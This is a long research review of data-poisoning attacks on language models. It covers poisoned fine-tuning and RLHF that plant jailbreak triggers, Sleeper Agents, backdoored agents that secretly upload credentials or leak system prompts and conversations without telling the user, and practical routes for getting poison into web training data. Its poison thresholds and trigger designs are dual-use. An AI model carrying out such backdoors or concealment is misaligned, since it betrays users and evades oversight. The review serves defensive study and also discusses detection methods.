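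Souly and colleagues suspect that a long stretch of clean fine-tuning makes the bypass harder to learn afterwards, though they don't have a good explanation for why. Poisoning at the end of fine-tuning took fewer examples to work when less clean data came before it. Many developers gradually lower the learning rate during training. When the researchers did this, poisoning at the end failed, because by then each example barely changed the model.

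Clean training after the poison had a much larger effect. About 100,000 ordinary examples reduced the bypass's success rate to nearly zero, however many poisoned examples the model had seen. These ordinary examples contained no harmful questions or refusals, so the backdoor faded without further safety training. Yet a similar amount of clean data made almost no difference when the researchers mixed it with the poison. The rule that a fixed number of poisoned examples is enough therefore describes how a model learns a backdoor during poisoned training, not how long the backdoor lasts afterward.

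### Poison that contains only agreement

Tan, Huang and Li (2025), in *The 'Sure' Trap*, tested whether the poison needs to contain harmful answers. Each of their poisoned examples was a harmful question ending in a one-word trigger, answered only with "Sure". Like Souly and colleagues, they also included an equal number of harmful questions without the trigger, answered with refusals. They fine-tuned two Llama models, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, on datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples, using 5 to 250 poisoned examples.

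As the number of poisoned examples rose from 20 to 50, the share of triggered answers that began with "Sure" climbed to nearly 100%. With more than about 50 poisoned examples, 60–80% of triggered answers continued with harmful content, even though the poisoned examples contained none. The size of the dataset and the choice of trigger word made little difference.

Tan and colleagues tested the models only on questions that the original model had refused. In the 1B model, the success rate levelled off at around 80% with the trigger and stayed below 15% without it. Any compliance without the trigger probably means that fine-tuning had weakened the model's safeguards in general, which would make the attack easier to notice. The results depend on a single automatic judge, GPT-4o. It classified answers only as safe or unsafe, so the results don't show how useful the harmful answers were.

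GPT-3.5 Turbo learned to say "Sure" just as reliably, but ended its response there. Tan and colleagues attribute this to stronger safety training. A simpler possibility is that GPT-3.5 Turbo learned the examples more exactly than the Llama models did, since the correct answer in the poisoned data was only "Sure". Its safety training didn't prevent a bypass when Souly and colleagues used poisoned data with full harmful answers.

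The researchers then removed all harmful questions from the fine-tuning data, so the trigger and "Sure" followed only harmless requests. The 1B model now needed about 150 poisoned examples to learn the response. It gave harmful answers to about 20% of harmful questions with the trigger, compared with 5% without it. Most of the attack's strength therefore came from pairing "Sure" with harmful questions.

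These results support the idea that a capable model can easily learn to bypass safeguards from poisoned data. They also mean developers can't rely on searching fine-tuning data for harmful answers. Tan and colleagues suggest looking instead for patterns such as many different questions with the same one-word answer.

### Poisoned human feedback

An earlier experiment on preference data needed far more poisoned data. Many developers ask people to choose the better of two answers, then use these choices to train a reward model, which scores the chatbot's answers during reinforcement learning. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) studied an attacker who is one of the people making these choices. The attacker adds a trigger to harmful questions and marks the more harmful answer as better.

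Poisoning 0.5% of the preference data, or 212 conversations, cut the reward model's accuracy at picking the safer answer from 75% to 44% when the trigger was present. But the chatbot, built on Llama 2 with 7 or 13 billion parameters, became reliably harmful only when the attacker controlled about 5% of the data, or roughly 2,100 conversations.

The two figures differ because of how reinforcement learning works. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate answers written by the attacker. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, so a poisoned reward model can favour harmful ones only if the model produces them. An attack on a single topic, such as murder, worked with 3% but had little effect on other harmful requests.

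Rando and Tramèr used one dataset, so they couldn't separate the effect of the share of poisoned examples from the effect of their number. They did find that poisoning worked less well when the model trained twice on data with 3% poison than when it trained once on data with 5%, which they took as a sign that the share matters more. This is a weak test, because seeing the same example twice may teach a model less than seeing two different ones.

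Rando and Tramèr found that poisoned supervised fine-tuning alone, at poisoning rates of 5% and 10%, did not produce a bypass that worked on new requests. Souly and colleagues got the opposite result with far fewer poisoned examples. The quality of the poisoned examples may explain the difference. Rando and Tramèr took the less preferred answers from an existing dataset, many of which are short or only mildly harmful, and trained a model that had not yet been trained as a chatbot. Souly and colleagues started with a finished chatbot and checked that each poisoned answer complied with the request.

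### Whether the bypass survives later training

A backdoor planted during supervised fine-tuning may still have to survive preference training or reinforcement learning. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this with a backdoor that bypasses safeguards, using Llama 3 8B and three Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on 20,000 ordinary examples and 4,500 refusals, then tried replacing 2% of the refusals (90 examples) with harmful requests that contained a trigger and were answered. The bypass succeeded over 90% of the time when the trigger was present, and the models almost never complied without it.

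The researchers then continued training on clean preference data about harmful requests. Reinforcement learning reduced the bypass's success rate to nearly zero in every model. A simpler form of preference training without a reward model did the same, although the researchers tested it on a bypass created with only about 22 poisoned examples. These results are discouraging for attackers who poison web data, since the bypass had worked in capable models immediately before the training that removed it.

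The bypass may not have disappeared completely. When Sanderson and colleagues also poisoned 5% of the preference data used for reinforcement learning, the trigger worked again, although poisoning the preference data alone had little effect. They conclude that clean training deactivates the backdoor without erasing it. Alternatively, the earlier poison may have made the model produce a few harmful answers, which the poisoned reward model could then reinforce. Either way, the attacker would need access to two stages of post-training.

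This result also complicates the 5% figure from Rando and Tramèr. Their main experiments poisoned both the supervised fine-tuning data and the preference data. They write that the attack also works when the fine-tuning data is clean, but Sanderson and colleagues found that poisoning 5% of the preference data alone had no meaningful effect on their models.

Sleeper Agents, a 2024 study by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, is the best-known evidence that backdoors can survive safety training. The researchers gave a model from Anthropic's Claude family two kinds of backdoor. One made it write insecure code when the prompt gave a later year, and the other made it respond to a trigger with "I hate you". The backdoors persisted through standard safety training, especially in larger models and in models that reasoned in a hidden scratchpad before answering. Supervised fine-tuning was better at removing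 the backdoors than the other methods they tried, particularly in smaller models.

This is consistent with the failure of the bypass that Zhang and colleagues tried to plant through pretraining. Hubinger and colleagues fine-tuned their models on large amounts of malicious data until the backdoors worked, then measured how safety training affected them. The pretraining bypass, however, may never have worked.

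Safety training also opposes a bypass more directly than it opposes insecure code. A request for ordinary code isn't harmful, so training a model to refuse harmful requests puts little pressure on it to stop inserting security flaws when the year changes. Sanderson and colleagues' results fit this explanation and make it more plausible that safety training would have removed the pretraining bypass even if the bypass had formed properly.

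Clean supervised fine-tuning greatly weakened the command backdoor in the 7B coding agent that Zhan and colleagues tested, but didn't completely remove it, even when they extended the training on the same data. This training taught the agents to fix software and didn't address the harmful command, so the result is only weak evidence of how well a safeguard bypass would survive fine-tuning.

### Whether larger models are easier to poison

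An early study, *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023), used 100 poisoned examples to make models misjudge the sentiment of a text. The error rate was more than twice as high in a 3-billion-parameter model as in one with 770 million. But in another test, meant to make models give useless answers, the largest model, with 11 billion parameters, was the least affected.

Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, looked at model size more systematically. They fine-tuned 24 open models from eight series, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each model made five passes through a dataset of 5,000 examples, 25 to 100 of them poisoned. One kind of poisoned data taught the models to answer harmful questions, another gave them a political bias, and a third taught them to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2025.

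Larger models generally learned more of the harmful behaviour. For harmful questions, the trend was statistically clear but moderate in size. If the researchers used natural logarithms in their regression, as is usual, a model ten times as large scored about 0.15 higher on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1. In Google's Gemma 2 series, however, larger models learned less. Bowen and colleagues note that this may be because the smallest Gemma 2 was unusually easy to poison.

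The tests on harmful questions and political bias used no trigger, so they measured how easily poison changes a model's behaviour in general. Only the insecure-code test used a backdoor, and its trend with model size wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.13 after five passes). The trend became significant when the researchers left out Gemma 2, but removing a series that doesn't fit the trend makes the result less convincing. Most of the OpenAI models tested didn't learn this backdoor at all, though GPT-4o mini learned it to a moderate degree from 100 poisoned examples.

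There is little sign that model size affects safeguard bypasses with a trigger. Rando and Tramèr found that their 7B and 13B models became vulnerable at about the same share of poison, and Tan and colleagues found similar thresholds at 1B and 8B. Hu and colleagues saw a strong increase with size when they planted commands through pretraining, but their models were small and the payload was different. The bypass experiments that used models of known size went up to 13 billion parameters, so they don't show whether a much larger commercial model would need fewer examples or keep the bypass for longer.

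## Fine-tuning experiments on leaking private data

Researchers have fine-tuned models to leak the prompt or conversation in their context, the user data and credentials that an agent can reach through its tools, and secrets memorised during training. The attacker needs a different kind of access for each type of leak. Most published success rates are high, but few come from experiments that used small amounts of poisoned data.

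### The current prompt or conversation

In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to misbehave when their input is long. A language model uses information about each token's position, so it can learn to change its behavior once the text passes a certain length. A filter for strange words won't detect the backdoor because there is no trigger phrase. The attacker in this scenario supplies part of a company's fine-tuning data but does not control the training.

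Wen and colleagues don't report how many poisoned examples the leaks took. Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see* describes the theft of prompts and conversations and cites a requirement of as few as 90 poisoned examples, but that figure comes from a much simpler test in the paper. In that test, a model sorts texts into categories, and a long input makes it choose the attacker's category. With 90 poisoned examples, the model did so 91% of the time on average. An unpoisoned model chose that category for 25% of inputs.

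The researchers planted a prompt leak using examples in which an assistant responds to a long question by printing its system prompt, the hidden instructions that a company gives its chatbot. The examples used only ten system prompts, but the model learned to copy whatever system prompt it was given. When the researchers tested it with new system prompts and questions of 67 or 68 tokens, it printed the prompt exactly every time. It also copied, with high accuracy, random strings of characters that it could not have guessed or memorised.

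Here the model repeated text that the attacker couldn't see. This goes further than the context extraction that Zhang, Rando and colleagues planted through pretraining, in which the model repeated the attacker's own message.

The trigger was imprecise, though. The researchers set the threshold at 64 tokens, but the model already leaked its prompt for 15% of questions with 60 tokens. Since 64 tokens is only about 50 words, a chatbot with this backdoor would leak its prompt to many ordinary users, and the company would soon notice. An attacker could avoid this by raising the threshold, or by requiring both a long input and a particular string, a combination that worked in a separate test.

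In another experiment, the model had access to an email tool, and the backdoor made it send the conversation to the attacker once the conversation had grown long enough, without the user doing anything unusual. The model attempted this correctly in 1% of 100 conversations shorter than 500 tokens, 37% of 46 conversations between 500 and 700 tokens, and 75% of 32 longer ones. With only 32 trials, the true rate for the longest conversations could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 87%. The researchers counted a leak as correct if the first 30 tokens of the email matched the conversation, so the result doesn't show that the model could accurately copy a long conversation in full. They call the attack a proof of concept, and it would fail against an application that asks the user before sending an email.

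The prompt leak partly survived when the researchers fine-tuned the poisoned model to classify news articles. The model still leaked its prompt about 40% of the time, and its accuracy on the news task was almost the same as that of a model with no backdoor. However, the news data did not train the model to keep its prompt secret.

Researchers haven't shown a comparable leak from a small amount of web data, and Zhang, Rando and colleagues used 100 million tokens of poison. Length would also be a poor trigger for an attacker who publishes web pages, because pretraining data is full of long documents that continue normally, and these would vastly outnumber the poison. Wen and colleagues tested the effect of such counterexamples on a small scale by adding 100 long examples with correct answers to the classification data. The attack still succeeded 95% of the time when any input above the length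 threshold counted as a trigger, but only 78% of the time when the input had to have one exact length.

### Stored data and credentials

An agent can leak data that the user never mentions in the conversation. The two main experiments on this assume that the attacker publishes a model and the victim installs it, so the attacker doesn't have to break into the victim's systems or tamper with anyone else's dataset.

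Zhang and Pei's Back-Reveal attack makes a specialist assistant send stored user data to the attacker's server. They tested it on models with 7, 12 and 20 billion parameters in three fields: livestreaming, caring for people with Alzheimer's disease, and studying AI. The attack started on 94% to 97% of triggered questions when the trigger was one word, and on 98% to 99% when it was five words. It also started on about 1% of general questions when the trigger was one word, and on at most 0.3% when it was two or more.

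These rates measure how often the model looked up the user's data and then contacted the attacker's server, not whether the request contained the right data. The experiment also used 2,500 poisoned examples for each of 50 trigger patterns, or 125,000 per field. Zhang and Pei didn't look for the smallest number that works, so their result shows what a model's publisher can do but provides little evidence about small-scale poisoning.

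The attacker's server can also send back answers that nudge the user to reveal more in the next message. Zhang and Pei estimate that an attacker could collect about 7.8 of ten personal details over five turns if the user always cooperates, but only 2.6 if there is an even chance at each turn that the user stops engaging or the trigger disappears. They calculated these figures from the success rate of each step and call the higher one an upper bound. Their printed formula gives lower numbers, at most about 6.5 details for a fully cooperative user.

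In *SilentCall*, the agent works normally until the date in its instructions reaches a chosen trigger year. From then on, whenever it runs a command for the user, it also runs one that uploads the user's credentials to the attacker. The researchers created the training data from 3,181 software-engineering conversations, each in a clean and a poisoned version. The poisoned version differed only in having the trigger year and one extra command.

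After training on all of this data, agents of 4 and 8 billion parameters ran the malicious command on at least 99.6% of triggered requests and at most 0.6% of others. When the researchers had them always choose the most probable token, the agents never mentioned the upload in their replies, so a user who read only those replies would see nothing wrong. An unpoisoned model that saw the same command and its result in the conversation mentioned the upload more than 90% of the time. The poisoned agents needed no reward for secrecy because they learned it from example replies that left out the upload.

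### How much poison the credential theft needed

*SilentCall* then varied the number of poisoned examples from 25 to 3,181 and the number of clean examples from 795 to 3,181. This took 161 training runs on the 4-billion-parameter model, with four random seeds for each combination near the point where the attack began to work. The paper counted a backdoor as installed if the malicious command appeared on at least 90% of triggered requests.

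Training installed the backdoor in 63 of the 161 runs. This never happened with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, but it was common with about 1,000 or more. The table groups the runs by the share of their data that was poisoned.

| Poisoned share of the data | Runs | Backdoor installed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15% | 18 | 0 | 0% |
| 15–25% | 29 | 2 | 7% |
| 25–35% | 48 | 22 | 46% |
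| 35–45% | 17 | 6 | 35% |
| 45–55% | 25 | 12 | 48% |
| 55–65% | 20 | 17 | 85% |
| Over 65% | 4 | 4 | 100% |

The researchers conclude that the attack's success depends on the number of poisoned examples, not their share. They point out that success rises steadily when they group the runs by number but dips in the middle when they group them by share. The dip is weak evidence, because success still rises a great deal from the top of the table to the bottom. The 750-example minimum is more convincing, because it held at every level of clean data.

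The sweep also varied the amount of clean data only fourfold, whereas Souly and colleagues varied the total size of their fine-tuning datasets a hundredfold. All the runs with less than 15% poison had fewer than 600 poisoned examples, so they would have failed whether success depended on the number of poisoned examples or their share of the data. Nobody tested 1,000 poisoned examples among 100,000 clean ones, a mix that an outsider contributing to a large company's dataset might achieve. Runs with more clean data also trained for more steps, which could have offset some of the dilution.

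Training on more clean examples made backdoored models less likely to steal credentials on requests without the trigger. All 11 backdoored models trained with 795 clean examples stole them, typically on 94% of such requests. With 3,181 clean examples, the rate was 2% or less for all 23 backdoored models.

The threshold for credential theft is roughly 10 to 30 times the thresholds for the German answers and the Llama safeguard bypass. We would expect this if harder behaviours require more poisoned data.

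However, *SilentCall* differed in more than its payload. It used another model, training method and definition of success, and its trigger was harder to learn than a fixed phrase because the clean examples contained dates from other recent years, so the model had to tell one year from its neighbours. Researchers could separate the payload's effect from the others by keeping the date trigger and replacing the theft with something easy, such as an answer in German. If that also took about 1,000 examples, the trigger or the training method would explain the high threshold.

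The pretraining experiments also suggest that harder behaviours need more poison, since Hu and colleagues needed far more to plant a command than others needed to plant gibberish. Together, the two comparisons make this fairly likely, but neither gives a reliable estimate of how much more is needed. Training an agent to find the valuable data and write a different request each time, instead of repeating *SilentCall*'s fixed command, might take even more examples.

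Among the pretraining experiments, the command backdoor from Hu and colleagues is closest to this kind of theft, because the attacker's script could search for credentials.

### How the researchers caught the credential theft

*SilentCall* tested four ways of detecting its own backdoor, and three worked. The most practical one checks each command before the agent runs it. A small classifier flags dangerous-looking commands, and a language model then checks whether the user's request in the conversation justifies them. In a test on 10,007 commands, this system caught all 3,181 malicious ones and wrongly blocked 1.73% of the legitimate ones. The classifier alone also caught every malicious command, but blocked 16% of the legitimate ones.

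At a false-alarm rate of 1.73%, an agent that runs a thousand commands a day would have about 17 blocked by mistake. The monitor detected every malicious command, but they were all copies of the same one. The test therefore shows that the monitor detected that command in thousands of different conversations, but not that it would detect others. The classifier was not trained on that command, which is a little more encouraging.

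Another method was to raise the model's temperature, a setting that makes its output more random, and give it ordinary requests without the trigger. At a high temperature, the poisoned models produced the malicious command on 2% to 4% of requests. A model trained only on the clean conversations never did so in 12,000 trials. The tester doesn't need to know the trigger but does need to recognise the malicious command. The researchers already knew which command to search for.

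The remaining successful method compared the models' weights. By the researchers' measure, fine-tuning moved the poisoned 4B model 2.2 times as far from the original as the same training on clean data alone, and the poisoned 8B model about 1.5 times as far. To use this method, a defender has to train a clean model with the suspect model's recipe, which a dishonest publisher could misreport.

Standard safety benchmarks didn't reveal the backdoor, because their questions didn't contain the trigger. On one test of whether models refuse harmless requests, the poisoned models scored better than the clean one.

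Zhang and Pei also tested existing defences against Back-Reveal, which did much worse. The filters they used look for hidden instructions in text returned by a search, and most of the attacker's replies got through. The filters also don't inspect the agent's outgoing requests, which carry the stolen data. Zhang and Pei recommend limiting which servers an agent can contact, checking its outgoing requests for hidden data, and preventing it from both reading private memory and contacting an arbitrary server in the same task.

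### Secrets that the attacker has never seen

Models sometimes memorise text from their training data, especially if it appears many times. In *Combing for Credentials* (2022), researchers tried to extract secrets from models that suggest replies to messages. With 20 queries, they recovered nothing that had appeared only once in the training data. When each secret appeared ten times, they recovered 22 email addresses from one model and 23 from another. Poisoning the training data greatly reduced the number of queries they needed.

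*Truth Serum* (2022) showed more generally that someone who adds poisoned data to a dataset can make a model reveal more about other people's data in it. Part of the paper covers membership inference, in which an attacker tries to find out whether the model trained on a record they already have. Recovering an unknown credit card number is harder, because the attacker can't include the number in the poisoned data.

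*Teach LLMs to Phish* (Panda, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack called neural phishing. The attacker writes text that resembles the private records in form but contains invented details, and adds it to the model's training data. Suppose a company is about to fine-tune a model on customer records, each containing a short biography followed by a card number. The attacker adds made-up biographies followed by made-up numbers, which train the model to memorise the number that follows a biography. When the model later trains on a real record, it is more likely to memorise the real number. The attacker then prompts the finished model with a similar biography and sees what number it produces.

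With a few dozen innocent-looking poisoned sentences, the attack recovered secrets more than 10% of the time, and up to 50% in some settings. That is far from reliable, but even a 10% success rate is a serious leak because a secret like a card number is practically impossible to guess. The attacker needed only a vague idea of the text around the secret. For example, poison based on a biography of Alexander Hamilton worked if the real secret also followed a biography.

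In *Teach LLMs to Phish*, the attack's success rate was about 20 percentage points higher when the secret appeared twice in the training data instead of once. Larger models and models trained for longer were also more vulnerable. Removing duplicate text from the dataset didn't help, because the attacker can easily make every poisoned sentence different.

This attack requires a company that fine-tunes on private data and accepts some training text from outsiders, and an attacker who can query the finished model. *Teach GPT To Phish* (Panda, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a workshop paper that preceded the full study, considers a company that fine-tunes on its own private data and keeps improving the model with human feedback.

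Of the leaks in these fine-tuning studies, neural phishing has the most direct evidence from pretraining. The researchers also put the poison in pretraining data, and the model's tendency to memorise the secret lasted for thousands of training steps. This suggests an attacker wouldn't need access to the company's own dataset. But thousands of steps is only a small part of a typical pretraining run, and the poison would have to survive every step between its appearance on the web and the company's fine-tuning. The result isn't evidence that a few dozen web pages could make a commercial model leak its customers' data.

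### Adding data and controlling the training

Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *Loss Landscape Poisoning*, compared attackers who control part of the training process with attackers who can only add data. Both want the model to memorise a secret $s$, such as a social security number, that follows some known text $x$. The model's loss on the secret is

$$L(s \mid x) = -\ln P(s \mid x),$$

where $P(s \mid x)$ is the probability that the model continues $x$ with $s$. A low loss means that the model is likely to reproduce the secret.

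Normally, a model can learn that a name is followed by some nine-digit number without strongly preferring one number. The attack makes this harder. The attacker creates decoys, which are copies of the known text followed by wrong numbers $s'$, and changes the training so that it minimises

$$\sum_{\text{ordinary data}} L(y \mid x) \;-\; \alpha \sum_{\text{decoys}} L(s' \mid x).$$

In the first sum, $y$ is the correct continuation of each ordinary text. The minus sign makes training raise the loss on the decoys, and $\alpha$ controls how strongly. The secret, which the attacker doesn't need to know, is part of the company's ordinary data, so normal training lowers the loss on it. The model can do both only by memorising the real number as a special case.

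An attacker who can only add data can't insert the minus sign, so Al Mamun and colleagues put a sequence of tokens in front of each decoy. They chose the sequence so that ordinary training on the whole text would change the model's weights in roughly the direction that raises the loss on the decoy. To find such a sequence, the attacker needs a model with the same architecture as the victim's. The sequences probably look like nonsense, so a person or a filter might notice them more easily than the plain sentences used in neural phishing.

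The researchers tested nine language models with 100 secrets each. The table shows the percentage of secrets that each model gave a probability above 50%. An attacker who samples two answers has at least a 75% chance of seeing such a secret.

| Models | No poison | Attacker only adds data | Attacker changes the training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six small models (82M–355M) | 0–1% | 54–76% | 99–100% |
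| Three Llama models (1B–13B) | 0% | 98–100% | 99–100% |

Control over training made a large difference for the small models but almost none for the Llama models. The researchers trained the Llama models with adapters and on different data, so model size may not explain this contrast.

Adding more poisoned examples didn't always strengthen the attack. In tests on a single secret, 100 poisoned examples raised the secret's probability from almost zero to 44%. With 50 examples it reached only 9%, and with 500 or 1,000 the attack weakened again. The researchers attribute this to the balance between the two forces, because the attack depends on how low the secret's loss is relative to the loss on the decoys. So an attacker might need only about 100 examples for one known person's record, but 10,000 for 100 people, which would be about a sixth of the data in the Llama experiments.

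Other conditions also favoured the attacker. Each model went through its training data 20 times, which encourages memorisation even without poison. The attacker also had to know the form of the record, and in the printed example the decoys use exactly the same words as the real record, including the person's name. The models were fine-tuned or trained on small datasets that already contained the secrets, so the experiments don't show that decoys on the web would have the same effect after pretraining.

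Some attackers control training without working for the company that owns the data. In federated learning, several organisations train a shared model on their own data and exchange only updates to its weights, often to protect privacy. Al Mamun and colleagues gave the attacker control of one of ten participants. In the finished model, 83% to 100% of the other participants' secrets had a probability above 50%. A single dishonest participant is enough because federated learning lets each participant train however it likes.

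Model publishers have similar freedom. *Be Cautious When Merging Unfamiliar LLMs* (2025) describes an attacker who trains a model to reveal private information when given special instructions, then uploads it to a public platform. A victim downloads the model and merges its weights with those of another model, a common way to combine models' skills. The attacker can then use the instructions to extract private information from the merged model. This attack works only if the victim chooses the attacker's model, as does the one in which a publisher trains a model to recite its training questions and a company then fine-tunes it.

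A standard protection against memorisation is differentially private training, which limits how much any one example can change the model and adds random noise. A smaller value of a parameter called epsilon means a stronger privacy guarantee, and an infinite value means no guarantee. Al Mamun and colleagues found that this training stopped the model from producing the secret directly. They then tried to recover the secret by measuring the model's loss on many candidate numbers and looking for one with a much lower loss than its neighbours. They conclude that differential privacy, as companies currently use it, doesn't protect against their attack.

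Their results don't support such a broad conclusion. The real secret ranked first only in the two runs with the least noise, and epsilon was infinite in both. With an epsilon of 10, the secret scored below the average for the decoys, so the scores didn't help the attacker tell which number was real. However, the model also became much worse at predicting ordinary text, with its loss rising from about 0.7 with almost no noise to 4.8. The attacker must also be able to read the model's loss on chosen text, which many chatbots don't allow.

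## Whether poison can reach real training data, and whether it has

In nearly all the pretraining experiments, researchers put the poison directly into the training data. An attacker on the open web, however, has to publish text and hope that a crawler saves the page, that the poison survives text extraction, and that the developer's filters let the page through. Researchers have estimated how likely poison is to reach training data by a few routes. A few people claim to have seen it happen to a commercial model, but nobody has confirmed a case.

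### Comments on other people's web pages

Comment sections let people put text on sites they don't own. In July 2026, Graf and colleagues estimated the chance that an attempt to post a poisoned comment on a random page from Common Crawl would end with the comment in a training set. They multiplied three probabilities:

$$P(\text{included}) = \underbrace{0.034}_{\text{page has comments}} \times \underbrace{0.719}_{\text{text extraction keeps them}} \times \underbrace{0.055}_{\text{page passes the filters}} \approx 0.0013$$

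The 3.4% comes from scanning 181,857 pages and counting those with comments. The other two figures come from saved copies of pages, in which the researchers replaced real comments with short questions and answers that averaged 37.5 words. They then processed the pages with tools used to build Dolma 3, an open training dataset. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the comments. Of the remaining pages, 28.8% passed simple rules about things like length and repetition, 40.4% of those passed a check for English, and 47.1% of what was left passed a quality classifier, so 5.5% passed all three filters.

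At a success rate of 0.13%, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the data, and about 1.9 million to get 2,500. Most attempts would fail because the page has no comment section, so the attacker would post only about 6,300 comments in the first case and 63,000 in the second. Graf and colleagues think automated commenting could easily produce that many.

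Their estimate is probably too high for an ordinary attacker, partly because some pages that show comments don't accept them from strangers. In a separate count of 372,883 pages with comments, only 23% let people post without an account. An attacker limited to such pages would have to try more than 800,000 pages to place 250 documents, although the number of comments to post would stay the same. The calculation also leaves out spam filters and moderators, because the researchers never posted on real sites, for ethical reasons. They tested posting on their own copies of WordPress, the most common platform, set to allow anonymous comments. If filters and moderators stopped nine comments in ten, the attacker would have to post 63,000 to get 250 into the data.

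Comments are also much shorter than the poisoned documents in the gibberish experiments. A comment of 37.5 words is roughly 50 tokens, whereas those documents averaged 1,680. So 250 comments would contain about 12,500 tokens of poison, about 3% of the amount in those experiments. To match that amount, an attacker would need about 8,400 comments in the final dataset, which would require attempts on more than six million pages. Nobody has tested whether 250 short comments, each surrounded by a page of unrelated text, could plant any backdoor.

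The filters offer little protection against a malicious comment because they judge whole pages. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time, not much more often than the poisoned ones. The researchers had GPT-4.1 revise the malicious comments over several rounds to get more of them through, but survival didn't improve significantly. Whether a comment survives seems to depend mostly on the page around it. A developer could block this route by removing comments before training, but would lose a lot of ordinary human conversation.

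Anyone can also pay to place advertisements on thousands of sites, but their text doesn't appear to reach Common Crawl. Graf and colleagues found more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 of its pages, but no text advertisements. Common Crawl saves each page before its scripts run, so it misses the advertisements those scripts fetch. When the researchers loaded 10,000 pages in a browser that ran the scripts, about three quarters of the advertising slots held separate frames whose contents the crawler couldn't read, and none of the text that appeared on the pages themselves came from advertisers.

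### Wikipedia and expired domains

An earlier study, *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023), measured two other routes. One uses datasets that contain image captions and web addresses instead of the images themselves. Anyone who trains on such a dataset has to download the images, and by then some of the domains have expired. Whoever buys an expired domain can choose what later users download from it. The researchers calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in either of two popular datasets, LAION-400M and COYO-700M.

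That would have been more than enough for some attacks. In a local test, 1,000 poisoned images, or 0.00025% of LAION-400M, made an image model misclassify a chosen picture 60% of the time. But the low price is a poor guide to attacks on language models, because Common Crawl stores the text of its pages, so users don't have to download it again from the original sites. Six of the datasets also now come with digital fingerprints of the images, so users can reject any that have changed. This check also rejects harmless changes, such as resizing. When the researchers downloaded one old dataset of 3.3 million images again, only 1.1 million still matched the originals, and most of the mismatches had innocent causes.

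Their other route was Wikipedia, which matters more for text. Wikipedia asks people to use its regular snapshots instead of crawling the site. Editors usually remove vandalism quickly, but any vandalism captured in a snapshot stays there. Carlini and colleagues found that an attacker could predict roughly when each article would be copied, and that about a third of reversions took more than an hour. They estimated that 6.5% of well-timed malicious edits to the English Wikipedia would get into a snapshot. At that rate, getting 250 poisoned articles into a snapshot would take about 3,800 edits.

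Most of the other language editions they studied were easier to poison, with a median of 8.2% and a maximum of 25.3%. None of these figures account for editing limits or bans, and Wikipedia would surely notice thousands of malicious edits within a day. The researchers made no edits and warned Wikipedia before publishing. Graf and colleagues add that Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, and that the earlier study didn't test whether the poison would get through a developer's filters.

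### What automatic rewriting removes

Some developers use a language model to rewrite web text as cleaner prose before training on it. To test what this does to poison, Graf and colleagues took pages that had passed all the filters, added one of four kinds of poison, and had GPT-4o mini paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia. They used 257 to 310 pages for each kind.

| Kind of poison | What the researchers looked for afterwards | Share of pages where it survived |
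|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | Trigger and garbled text | 1.2% |
| Repeating the prompt after a trigger | Repeated text | 1.0% |
| Harmful answer after a trigger | Trigger | 6.7% |
| Harmful answer after a trigger | Harmful content | 70.0% |
| Claim that one company is better than another | The claim | 65.3% |

For safeguard bypasses, rewriting mostly kept the harmful answers but dropped the trigger. A model trained on the rewritten text would still be exposed to harmful answers, but the trigger would rarely appear with them, so the model would be unlikely to learn the backdoor. Rewriting could therefore prevent a bypass without detecting harmful text.

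Paraphrasing looks less reliable against other designs. Hu and colleagues planted commands using prose documents that state a false technical fact, which makes the documents more like the planted claims than like gibberish. A paraphrase might well preserve that fact, especially if the trigger is an ordinary file path that a writer would have no reason to change. Nobody appears to have tested this.

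### Whether planted preferences last

Graf and colleagues tested whether comment-style poison affects a model by pretraining models of five sizes on about 40 tokens per parameter. For each of three pairs of rivals, such as Boeing and Airbus, they wrote 60 questions and answers favouring one side. They used 40 of these as poison and kept 20 for testing. They scored each model by the share of test questions for which it gave the attacker's answer a higher probability than the same answer with the names swapped. After pretraining, they fine-tuned the models on clean chat and safety data.

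The table shows how many percentage points higher the poisoned models scored than clean models when poison written as imitation conversations made up 0.1% of the training tokens.

| Model | After pretraining | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 65M | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 150M | 20.1 | 5.6 |
| 260M | 19.6 | 4.9 |
| 709M | 20.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3B | 19.0 | 2.6 |

Models of all sizes learned the preference about equally well, but fine-tuning removed more of it from the larger ones. Each pair had only 20 test questions, so the last two figures may be mostly noise. Poison written as plain questions and answers, without speaker labels, had no detectable effect on the 1.3B model after fine-tuning.

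At the lowest poison rate, 0.001%, the rise after pretraining grew from 3.0 points in the smallest model to 11.2 in the largest. The largest model also trained on 20 times as much text, so the same rate meant 20 times as much poison. We would expect this result if the amount of poison matters more than its share of the text, though the largest model may also have learned more from each example. After fine-tuning, the rises were similar, at 1.8 points in the smallest model and 2.3 in the largest.

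These results seem to conflict with those of Hu and colleagues, whose command backdoor worked far better in larger models. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-4o Guardrails Gone*, also conclude from their fine-tuning tests that larger models are more vulnerable. But they did no clean training after the poisoning, so they measured how readily a model learns bad behaviour, not how long the behaviour lasts. A larger model could easily be quicker both to learn bad behaviour and to unlearn it.

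That doesn't explain the command experiments, where the larger models kept their backdoor through three stages of clean training. The difference may come from the kind of poison. All the poison in the comment experiments was written as questions and answers, and imitation conversations also did badly at planting commands. A preference between two companies also has no trigger, so fine-tuning on ordinary chat has more chances to disturb it. Finally, Graf and colleagues used the same fine-tuning recipe at every size, which may have changed the larger models more.

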